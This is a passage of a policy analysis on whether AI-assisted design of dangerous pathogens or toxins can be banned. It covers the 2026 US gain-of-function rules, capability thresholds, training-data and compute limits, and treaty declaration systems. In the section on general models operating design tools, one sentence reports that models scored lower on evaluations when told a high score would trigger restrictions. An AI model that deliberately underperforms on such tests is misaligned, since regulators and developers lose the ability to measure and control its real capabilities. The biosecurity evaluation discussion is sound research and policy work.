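The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the 2017 system in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, the auditors concluded that the phrase "reasonably anticipated" allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations". HHS therefore could not be sure it was reviewing every proposal it should, and the auditors recommended a clear standard. They also found that the policy did not make clear how HHS reviewed and approved the proposals it received.

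The HHS panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this was because few scientists wanted to do such research or because agencies interpreted the standard narrowly and referred few projects. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS does not consistently reveal how many projects involve these pathogens.

Officials applied a much broader definition in 2025. Executive Order 14292 listed nearly the same seven results as the 2026 policy, and in June the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced that it would terminate some projects and suspend others under the order. NIH suspended more than 40 awards, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV. The group counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis and described them as basic research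 to understand the bacterium. A letter from NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Tuberculosis dominates the list, even though many people associate it with engineered pandemics. One likely reason is that drug resistance is a growing problem among patients, which makes it an obvious subject for research. A study of how the bacterium resists a drug can come close to the third item on the list of dangerous results, even if its purpose is to find a better drug. The consequences test should have separated harmless studies from dangerous ones, but NIH suspended the awards before anyone outside the agency could see how it had applied the test to each one.

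Officials also disagreed about which test to use. According to NIH's account, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH had asked its infectious-disease institute for projects that "could potentially" meet the definition. The institute's staff compiled a list, then removed projects they judged not to be dangerous gain-of-function research. Memoli overruled them and ordered a pause for the full list. NIH called the staff's judgement inappropriate because the question was what might be covered, which is a fair reading of "potentially". But the staff knew the research best, and they evidently thought many of the paused projects were not dangerous.

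This is a poor measure of how well reviewers agree, because the two sides were answering different questions. A proper test would give several panels the same proposals and instructions, have them work separately, and compare their decisions.

Experts also disagreed about five cases of suspected biological misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* reports their comments to *Science* second-hand and is openly partisan. Kristian Andersen, a biologist, called the work "just basic research", while some people with security backgrounds treated the cases as warnings of a coming disaster. Wain-Hobson objects that one project involved gain-of-function research on chikungunya virus, which is barred from US federal funding. Work can fit both descriptions, because "basic research" describes a purpose, and scientists can pursue it by making a pathogen more dangerous.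 A list of results can therefore cover work that an intent test would miss.

### Will scientists abandon useful research?

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on this research, supported the earlier reforms. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus because it was clearer than the old guidance, though he wanted the government to publish more about the research it reviewed (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He cautiously supported the 2025 executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He was less favourable about the 2026 text. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), he said the ways officials might implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

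Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, also welcomed the 2024 policy, though she thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. In 2026 she told Reardon she believed the new policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease. Scientists who cannot tell whether a project is permitted may choose a safer subject, especially since a mistake can now cost them years of federal funding. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) objected that the policy's broad categories would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. In 2025 the society had written to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, protesting the suspensions, which it said had stopped research essential to public health.

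The government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to allow, whatever researchers might learn from them. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presents the policy as the first explicit federal prohibition on research that "can significantly endanger American lives". According to the text, the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures. On this view, refusing such experiments outright protects the public better than adding another committee that approves nearly every proposal.

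The government's doubts about the benefits have some support. The GAO concluded in 2026 that research modifying potential pandemic pathogens had advanced knowledge of how they infect people and cause disease, but found no broad agreement on its practical benefits. In August 2026, Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research in the Baltimore Sun as necessary for fighting future pandemics. Wain-Hobson replied in *Headwinds and harm* that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous part, and asked for one example in which the dangerous part had helped produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

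His question is good, but it assumes officials can separate the dangerous part from the rest, and the 2025 suspensions give reason to doubt that. Neither side has yet measured a chilling effect from the 2026 policy, which was expected to take effect only in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). A fall in applications for tuberculosis or influenza research, with no similar fall in neighbouring fields, would support Gronvall's prediction.

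### Why the prohibition stops at the computer

The 2026 policy treats a design differently from the organism made from it. If a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent based on in silico research, the policy applies and reviewers check the agent against the definition. But the prohibition does not cover "purely computational" research, even when scientists use software to design new kinds of biological agent, provided that no "entity of concern" takes part. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

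An entity of concern is a country, institution or person on a list that the government is to publish. The policy bars federal funding for all life-science research, dangerous or not, that is conducted in a country of concern or by a listed institution or person outside the United States. A harmless computer model of a wheat disease could lose its funding because of a foreign partner, while an American university could use federal money to search for a more transmissible virus on a computer. The exception may help keep knowledge from rival states, but it applies regardless of how dangerous the computation is.

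One argument against restricting computational work is that a file cannot infect anybody. Two engineers who work on vaccine manufacturing and health security add, in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, that each step from a design to a working organism gives others a chance to reduce the risk. Many designs also fail. Wain-Hobson notes in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* that 16 of the 285 AI-designed genomes that researchers built produced working bacterial viruses, a success rate of 5.6%. Rules on computation could also cover much ordinary biology. *Virologist Opinions*, a study based on interviews with virologists, warns that poorly designed rules could limit AI's benefits without meaningfully reducing biological risk.

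The main counterargument is that computers increasingly do what used to require an experiment. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper on reviewing risks before researchers build a model, gives the example of determining which hosts a dangerous virus can infect and how mutations affect it. This once required animal experiments, but biological AI models can increasingly predict the answers. If the models become accurate enough, a federally funded team could learn from a permitted computer search much of what it could not lawfully learn in the laboratory. The policy's definition of significant consequences also includes an "information hazard", meaning harm that comes from knowledge itself, and such knowledge can be stored in a computer file as well as in a laboratory notebook.

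The earlier 2024 policy did not settle the matter either, as its discussion of in silico research was limited. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* says the policy made recommendations on computational risks, and proposes using the long experience with dangerous experiments to decide which abilities of AI models deserve concern. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey also called for updated rules in *Nature* in 2026. As quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, they proposed that policies on dual-use research of concern should reflect emerging risks from AI and other new technology, while acknowledging the wider benefits of genetically modifying viruses. Their proposal supports bringing AI into the rules, but it is too general to show which computations the rules should cover.

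A funding agency can defend drawing the boundary at the laboratory, because most predictions will be wrong or harmless and the agency can refuse to pay for the next step. If legislators copied the definition into a ban on AI optimisation, they would leave out nearly everything they wanted to regulate, because the AI system would finish its work before the laboratory stage, where the ban would first apply.

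### One project under the 2026 rules

Suppose the vaccine group works at a university with federal funding and uses an AI program to rank influenza variants by how well each would escape current vaccines. The group will give the ranking to a vaccine manufacturer.

The policy excludes purely computational research, so the project is exempt however a reviewer judges the policy's other tests. The project counts as life-science research, which the policy defines to include bioinformatics, but it probably does not count as research "with a biological agent", because the group has only files. If a reviewer disagreed, the closest match on the list would be the second result, disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness. The program rewards exactly that, so the reviewer might conclude that the project is intended to produce it. But the project has produced only a prediction, and without a physical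 virus there is little risk that it will produce the result itself. An accurate ranking could still be an information hazard, so the project might not pass the consequences test.

Small changes to the project would alter the answer.

| Version of the project | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The group only computes the ranking | Not prohibited |
| It tests the predictions with a harmless stand-in that cannot cause disease | Probably not prohibited |
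| It plans to make the highest-scoring variants as live viruses | Prohibited if reviewers think the consequences could be serious |
| A partner in a country of concern does part of the computing | Prohibited, even if the computing is harmless |
| A company with no federal funding makes the live viruses with its own money | Outside the prohibition |

In the last version, the company could do work that the university could not, because the policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures. It warns them that failure to do so may affect their eligibility for federal money later. As Jones Day (2026) noted in November, the government accepts that it needs a new statute to stop all such research. A ban on AI systems would also need a statute, since companies pay for many of the most capable models themselves.

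Legislators could remove the computational exclusion and apply the list to designs as well as organisms. "Achieves" would then have to include predicting a result, and the statute would need to specify how reliable the prediction must be. The influenza group's search would match the list from its first round, as would a weapons designer's search for the same variants. Prohibiting every match would therefore deprive vaccine makers of the forecast. If a match instead required a permit, an official could compare the scoring function with the seven results before the search began, without asking what the group intended. This would be close to how the Fink committee originally used its list, except that a licensing body would replace the discussion among experts.

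Even then, the list would not cover a drug company's search for small molecules, because the 2026 definition includes toxins from living things but not synthetic poisons. A chemical version would need its own list of results, and the obvious entry, high toxicity to humans, would match some cancer drugs that companies are trying to make.

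## Can the ban be defined by abilities, training data or computing power?

A list of forbidden results applies to projects, so it doesn't cover a publisher who only releases a molecule generator for others to use. A drafter could cover the publisher by regulating the program itself through a measurable property, such as its abilities, its training data or the computing power used to train it. None of these requires proof of anyone's aims, and developers can know what data and computing power they will use before they build the model.

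### Naming the dangerous abilities

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a 2025 paper by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, starts from the dangerous results listed in the 2024 US research policy and describes what an AI model would have to be able to do to help bring about each one. Where the policy lists making a toxin more potent, for example, the paper lists designing toxic molecules or proteins. The paper classed only one of these abilities as fully realised and scientifically validated when it was published: generating versions of viruses that escape immunity. Gene therapists want the same ability because patients' immune systems may attack the harmless viruses used to deliver genes.

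One proposal for testing AI models is deliberately written without naming pathogens. A list is easy to follow, but an AI model may design something that is not on it, and officials who rely on the list may stop looking for new dangers. Under this proposal, testers would first check for abilities that could lead to a pandemic, because a contagious disease keeps spreading while a toxin harms only the people it reaches. That order is sensible for testers with limited time, but a weapons ban that adopted it would put chemical weapons last.

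Pannu and colleagues propose testing models before release, with thresholds and responses fixed in advance, but they acknowledge that the abilities they list are still generic. For example, "designing toxic molecules" does not specify how toxic the molecules must be or how often the designs must work. Testing a design normally means making it, which can be dangerous, so the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests that measure a similar but harmless skill. A prosecutor relying on such a test would have to persuade a court that success at the harmless task proved the harmful ability.

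An ability threshold would also hinder the vaccine group. If the law banned models that predict immune escape above a certain accuracy, vaccine designers could use only models too inaccurate to help them much.

### The thresholds that companies use

Developers of large general-purpose models already set their own ability thresholds. OpenAI calls a model "High" capability if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 if it could significantly help more expert groups make new and far more destructive ones. CB-2 is closer to what a ban on optimisation would cover, because it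 concerns new weapons.

In 2025, OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards to GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that they had reached the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed the relevant threshold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. That judgement therefore depended on how much help the model could give and with what kind of weapon, and reasonable experts could disagree about both.

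These companies take precautions when they cannot show that a model is safe. This makes sense when the precaution is an extra filter on the model's answers, because an unnecessary filter does fairly little harm. It would be a poor basis for a conviction, since a prosecutor has to show that the model is dangerous. The companies also write the thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results themselves, and some keep their test questions secret because the questions could be hazardous. A regulator could take over the testing, but it would have the same reason for secrecy, and developers could complain that they had never seen the test for the rule they broke.

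### Scoring the specialised tools

In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index that rates the misuse risk of biological AI tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The researchers defined eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments, and collected 1,131 tools from the literature, experts and targeted searches. They narrowed these to 367 with potentially leading abilities, and then to 57 that represented different tasks and types of software. They gave each of the 57 an overall rating based on its maturity, its availability and its abilities relevant to misuse.

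RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", indicating high concern, and 15 "Amber", needing a case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Bengio and colleagues draw on these results when they report that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. The second percentage represents eight tools out of 13, so reclassifying one tool would change it by almost eight points. The 57 tools were also deliberately chosen from among leading tools, so the 23% does not apply to biological software in general.

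The openness of the Red tools partly reflects the scoring, which rates a tool that anyone can download higher than an equally capable private one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports a more informative result. The index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and its accessibility, so developers evidently were not keeping the more dangerous tools private.

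The index would make an awkward legal definition for the same reason. If someone posted a tool's code online, the tool could move from Amber to Red without gaining any ability. That is reasonable for a measure of risk, but a ban based on the index would ban publishing certain tools, and a weapons designer who kept a capable program secret would get a better rating than a university that shared one. The researchers use the ratings to decide which tools need urgent testing. RAND is now developing a calculator for developers to rate their own tools, and says the result will not serve as a safety certificate.

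### When a general model operates a specialised tool

Rating tools one at a time can also miss risks that arise when somebody connects them. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when a general-purpose model plans the work and an agent runs the design software repeatedly.

In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can operate protein-design software. They divided a dual-use design project into a planning task and eight practical tasks, and gave each of 15 models ten attempts at every task. They withheld the details that could help someone misuse the work. Seven models refused every task. Of the other eight, only one completed every practical task perfectly at least once. Multiplying its success rates for the eight practical tasks, as the researchers suggest, gives it roughly a 3% chance of completing the whole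 sequence perfectly.

Eleven specialists tried three of the tasks without AI. They operated the design software about as well as the best models, or better, but most of the models wrote more complete plans, and the best ones were better at choosing among the finished designs. Cai and colleagues conclude that language models can substantially lower the barriers to protein design, though they remain inconsistent at strategy. All 15 models date from 2025, so the best models now available would probably score higher. The scoring also relied on computer predictions and published findings, so nobody knows whether the designs would have worked in a laboratory.

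The seven models earned no score because their developers had blocked such requests, so the results don't show whether they could do the work. An ability-based ban could judge a model as users receive it, with its safeguards on, or by what it could do without them. Judging models with safeguards on would reward companies for adding them. Judging them without safeguards would be safer where weights are open, because users can then remove the safeguards, but it might forbid most leading models, including those that reliably refuse. Bengio and colleagues add that in some experiments models scored lower than usual when told that a high score would lead to restrictions, so a low score may not prove a lack of ability.

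### Restricting the training data

Biological AI tools are likely to keep needing large datasets because they work by learning patterns from data, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). A regulator could therefore restrict the data from which a model learns the most dangerous skills. More than 100 researchers endorsed this idea after a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists had drawn up safety rules for genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) developed the idea.

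*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The levels, summarised here, are preliminary.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
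| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs, download limits and a stated purpose |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, persist or avoid detection | Verified identity, with hardware keys and traceable copies |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and medicines | Approval for each use, within a secure computing environment |
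| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Advance screening, with the closest tracking |

For levels 3 and 4, scientists would send their code to a secure computer system instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Medical researchers in England already analyse confidential patient records this way, through OpenSAFELY. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside the system. The rules would cover only newly created data, and officials would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. They would have to do this very quickly, because scientists need to share data most urgently in the first weeks of an epidemic, when officials may still be deciding whether it is serious.

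Some evidence suggests that withholding training data works. ESM3's developers left viral proteins out of the protein model's training data, and its performance on tests involving viruses fell noticeably. Evo 2, a model of whole genomes, made poor predictions about human viruses after its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms. Both results concern general skill with viruses, and neither shows how much harder it became to design a dangerous one.

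Anyone who has a copy of a released model can train it further on the kind of data its developer left out. When researchers did this with Evo 2, it regained some of the lost ability, including a modest ability to identify variants that escape immunity. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering the data is not enough by itself. Pannu, who helped to write the proposal, argues that if outsiders can undo a developer's filtering, governments should control the data as well. Newsmax reported her as saying that legitimate researchers should have access, "but we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

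Her argument is stronger for future data than for the many viral sequences that are already public, which the proposal would leave alone. The proposal relies on functional data being scarce. These measurements of how a change in a virus affects its behaviour take expertise and money to produce, so a small group could not easily replace them. However, Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive, and that the levels would need revision if this approach became good enough. A state weapons laboratory could also make its own measurements.

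The wording of the levels also needs to be more objective. Bloomfield and colleagues define levels 1 to 4 as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, but they criticise older US policies for asking scientists to make judgements using the same phrase, which government auditors had found subjective. They want an independent Pathogen Data Board to replace it with objective classifications based on virus family, data type and quantity. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, a committee would review this by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal. Unlike the funding rules, the system would cover private companies.

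A drafter could base a clear offence on such a list, because a court would only have to decide whether the defendant had obtained or shared controlled data without permission. The vaccine group could still do its work, though more slowly and on someone else's computer system. But the levels cover only pathogens, so they would not affect the publisher's molecule generator or the drug company's toxicity model, and extending them to toxicity data would hamper drug companies.

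There is also political pressure in the other direction. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that the White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets to speed up discoveries. RAND's August strategy, by contrast, recommends protecting biological tools and datasets. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) says some of the same resources are behind today's most exciting medical advances.

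### Counting the computing power

Computing power is the easiest of the three to measure. Engineers count the arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, that a computer carries out while training a model. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data to the Department of Commerce if the training used more than 10²³ operations. The threshold for other models was a thousand times higher, at 10²⁶. At least two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, have exceeded the lower threshold. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement.

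The threshold left out small specialised models, as a common rule of thumb shows. Training many models takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of pieces of data it processes in training. A small specialised model might have 100 million values and train on 10 billion pieces of data, which would take about 6 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁰, or 6 × 10¹⁸, operations. That is less than one sixteen-thousandth of the threshold. A model can be this small if it does only one task, such as predicting toxicity, because it doesn't need to learn the whole of biology. Zakaria observes that people can develop many biological design tools with modest computing power and open datasets.

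Lowering the threshold far enough to include such models would cover much ordinary university research. It would also not separate dangerous models from safe ones, because size is a poor guide to purpose or content. Evo 2 was well over the limit, although its developers left out the viruses that worried them most. A small model trained only on dangerous functional data would be far below it. The order's lower threshold also did not apply to models of small molecules, which are not biological sequences.

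A threshold for training compute does not count the computing used afterwards for optimisation. A weapons designer could download a trained generative model and run it for a month, scoring millions of candidates, without training anything. A threshold for the search would have to count the operations in every round, and drug companies would probably exceed it more often than weapons designers would.

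### The European classification dispute

The European Union also uses a threshold of 10²³ operations, but it considers what a model produces as well. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the AI Act, with stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission's guidelines (paragraph 17) treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. ESM3-large, the biggest version of the protein model, used about 10²⁴ operations, but it generates protein sequences, so it meets only the computing criterion.

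Hopkins (2025) argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that this leaves a dangerous gap. The act's code of practice lists biological attacks as a systemic risk, but a company could reasonably read the guidelines as excluding its biological model. She proposes two ways to include such models. The EU's AI Office could declare that protein sequences are a language, since the guidelines never specify human language. It could also use paragraph 20, which covers a model that fails the first test but "exceptionally, displays significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks.

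The first route is weak because a rule about language "as text or audio" was plainly written with human language in mind, and the guidelines' examples mention natural language, even though biologists speak of the language of proteins. The second is more promising because ESM3-large works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins, and others can adapt it to many purposes. Bengio and colleagues count some biological models as general-purpose AI for that reason, although their definition has no legal force. A company could reply that all these tasks belong to one field, and that a model that cannot write a letter or answer a question about history is not general in any ordinary sense.

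Even if the argument succeeded, ESM3-large would at first face only documentation duties, because the act presumes a systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations. The Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk, which would require safety evaluations and risk reduction, but its developer could still release it. Models developed solely for scientific research would remain exempt, and the small specialised tools would normally fall below the threshold.

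### Which measures suit a ban?

A criminal ban needs a boundary that people can recognise in advance and that seldom catches harmless work. A trigger for review can be rougher, because reviewers can let a harmless project continue. A ban based on controlled data could meet the stricter standard if a body like the proposed Pathogen Data Board published exact categories and kept them narrow. A legislature could then forbid unauthorised access to level 3 and 4 data, and forbid removing a model trained on the most hazardous data from its secure system. This would ban obtaining one input to a dangerous search, so someone who ran the search without that input would not break the law.

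Abilities are better suited to triggering a review than to defining the ban. The National Academies took a similar position in 2025, according to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), preferring responses tied to specified developments over blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. A developer whose model passed a set score on a proxy test would have to submit it for closer examination before releasing it. The offence would be skipping the examination or ignoring its result, which a prosecutor could prove without persuading a jury that the model could design a weapon. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes holding such reviews earlier, before anyone builds the model. Reviewers would then have only the planned data and purpose as evidence, but they could act before the model was released and could no longer be recalled.

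Computing power can only be a first filter, and a poor one for specialised tools. It would still help identify the few very large biological models that deserve an ability test, since a developer can calculate in advance how much computing power a model will use. Tests based on computing power or training data would miss the drug company's toxicity model, which is small and contains no controlled pathogen data. A regulator would learn that the model's search had moved toward poisons only if the company had to report the search itself.

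## What would developers and laboratories have to declare?

A law could require the drug company to report its search before it starts, and again if it finds toxic compounds. Inspectors could then compare these declarations with the company's files. The law would also create an offence that prosecutors could prove by showing that a report was false or missing, without having to prove that anyone wanted a weapon.

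Customs law already works like this. Anyone may take any amount of cash out of the United States, but a traveller carrying more than $10,000 must report it, and someone who deliberately hides the money commits an offence even if they earned it honestly. The Supreme Court has limited such rules. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), it held that the government could not keep all of the $357,144 that a man had failed to report, because the money was lawful and the penalty was out of proportion to a reporting offence. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), it overturned a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered gun because registering it would have incriminated him.

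A weapons designer could try the same defence as Haynes if only people doing forbidden work had to file a declaration. That defence would be much weaker if thousands of lawful laboratories had to file the same form, and companies can't use it at all. Drafters therefore have a legal reason to include ordinary medical projects. They would also need to keep penalties moderate for failing to declare harmless research, and reserve heavy penalties for breaking the ban itself.

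### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed system of declarations. Companies report to their own government, which sends a national declaration to the OPCW. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of the least restricted listed chemicals, which industry uses widely. The limits for more dangerous chemicals are much lower. Governments must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making more dangerous chemicals.

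Governments must report on the past year within 90 days of its end. For the listed chemicals, they must also report what their plants expect to do in the coming year. Most entries are plain facts, such as an address, a product and a range of tonnages. In a normal year OPCW inspectors visit about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection, choosing many of them partly at random. They compare the declaration with the plant's records and equipment, and at some sites they take samples. Governments also report imports and exports, so the OPCW can compare the seller's figure with the buyer's. The figures often disagree, usually because the two countries count differently, but each mismatch gives officials something specific to ask about.

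Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013. Inspectors later found traces of chemicals it had not listed, and Syria amended the declaration many times. The inspectors could show that the declaration was incomplete without proving what Syria had meant to do with the items it left out.

The convention exempts laboratories that make very small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for medical research from declaring their work. This is reasonable because a smaller amount can harm fewer people. AI searches have no comparable measure of danger, since a small program on one computer may find a worse poison than a large one.

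### Voluntary reports on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but since 1987 its members have exchanged annual reports called confidence-building measures. Each government is supposed to complete six forms by 15 April, covering high-containment laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, publication policy, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. A small United Nations office in Geneva collects the reports and circulates them to the members, but it has no mandate to check them. Some governments also publish theirs.

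In the mid-2010s, somewhat over 40% of members of the Biological Weapons Convention filed their annual declarations in a given year. The share rose to about half in the early 2020s, which still left some 90 governments that filed nothing. Many of them are small states with little to report and few officials to report it, so a missing declaration is hardly evidence of a weapons programme. A completed declaration can also be misleading. The Soviet Union filed declarations in the late 1980s while running an enormous secret biological weapons programme. If AI declarations were equally voluntary and unchecked, they would mostly record the activities of developers with nothing to hide.

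### Nuclear research without nuclear material

The IAEA's Additional Protocol is the closest precedent for declaring research rather than materials. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency's inspectors focused on uranium and plutonium at declared sites, and Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme elsewhere. The agency approved the protocol in 1997 as a model agreement, and more than 140 states have brought their own versions into force.

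Under Article 2, a state gives the agency a general description and the location of its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the research uses no nuclear material. This covers work that the government funds, authorises or controls, or that others carry out on its behalf. For purely private research, the government must make "every reasonable effort" to report work on the most sensitive processes, such as enriching uranium. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol entering into force, and updates are due by 15 May each year.

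The IAEA compares the declarations with satellite images, scientific papers and other information. If it finds an inconsistency, it asks for an explanation and can then request access, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. A state that cannot let inspectors into a research site must try to satisfy them in another way.

South Korea's government made a disclosure in connection with its first declaration, which was due in 2004. It said that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, without its knowledge. A duty to declare can reveal such work because it gives an organisation a reason to question its own staff. Managers at a drug company could likewise learn about search results they had never read.

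The protocol covers only the making of nuclear fuel, so Iran's computer models of explosive devices would have fallen outside it. It also excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research". An AI declaration could not copy that exclusion, because a developer could describe almost any search as theoretical until a laboratory made one of the candidates it found.

### The attestations in the 2026 US policy

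The U.S. Government policy of July 2026, which bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, relies on attestations. An attestation is a signed statement that a project does or does not fall under a rule, with penalties if it is false. The process has five steps:

1. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist decides whether the project meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research, and confirms the answer in writing.
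2. An official designated by the institution certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. The institution also attests that the scientist's statement is correct.
3. The funding agency reviews the statements for proposals it is considering, and looks for dangerous work that the applicants have missed.
4. If the project may be dangerous, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution assess its risks and benefits. A single federal review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
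5. Once the work begins, the scientist keeps checking it and reports any change in its aims or key staff. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

Each year, institutions must also report to the agency that gives them most of their life-science funding any potentially dangerous research they carry out without federal money. The law firm Butler Snow, in *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, advises them to start preparing for this monitoring before agencies issue their guidance.

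Under the policy, an institution or scientist that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding immediately and be ineligible for life-science funding for up to five years. The penalty covers both deliberately false statements and failure "to recognize and report" dangerous research that nobody had expected, so a scientist could lose funding over an honest mistake. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya as saying that researchers, institutions and funders "will be held accountable" for evaluating and reporting such work.

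Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. A defendant can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The government must show that the defendant knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out or recklessly disregarded the truth, but it doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. A laboratory technician who knew of a false statement could bring the case on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered.

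The materiality clause helps the government but doesn't guarantee a win, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. The undefined phrase "substantial risk" is another obstacle, and Reardon reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the policy's wording will cause confusion. An investigator who sincerely thought the risk was small would have a good defence, but one who privately thought it was large would not, because the court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that what matters is what defendants actually believed, even if the rule was ambiguous.

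Attestations still require proof of a state of mind, but it is easier to prove whether a scientist believed a statement than whether the scientist wanted a weapon. A chemical declaration avoids much of that difficulty because a tonnage is either right or wrong, whereas an investigator's attestation is a judgement that reasonable experts may dispute. For an AI search, a drafter should ask developers for facts where possible and leave the judgement to the regulator.

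A regulator would learn little about AI searches from the policy in any case. Since the prohibition doesn't cover most purely computational work, the influenza group could truthfully sign a statement that its ranking of dangerous variants was permitted, and the government might never see the scoring function.

### Are the guidance and the review body in place?

The policy required a review body within 90 days, by 18 October 2026, and guidance for research institutions within 120 days, by 17 November. Neither was publicly known by 4 December, although an agency may have acted without announcing it. A Jones Day newsletter dated 17 November describes the policy without mentioning either, but that is only weak evidence that neither existed. The policy also gives each department 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue its own guidance, so some agencies may think they still have time.

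The delay affects projects that NIH has already stopped. According to NIH's notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research that NIH flagged as potentially dangerous will remain paused until NIH has set its own requirements. The *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, describes the same arrangement.

### What random audits would catch

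A negative attestation is a scientist's statement that a project is not dangerous. Each year the review body may, but need not, audit a random sample of up to 25% of these attestations. If it audits the full 25% and detects every false attestation in the sample, it has a 25% chance of catching any given false attestation. If a scientist makes five false attestations, the chance that all five avoid audit is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so the review body has about a 76% chance of catching at least one.

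These are upper limits. If a is the share audited and d is the probability that an audit exposes a false statement, the chance of catching at least one of n false statements is 1 − (1 − ad)ⁿ. The table gives results for some other assumptions.

| Share audited | Audits that expose a false statement | Chance of catching a single false statement | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
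| 25% | All | 25% | 76% |
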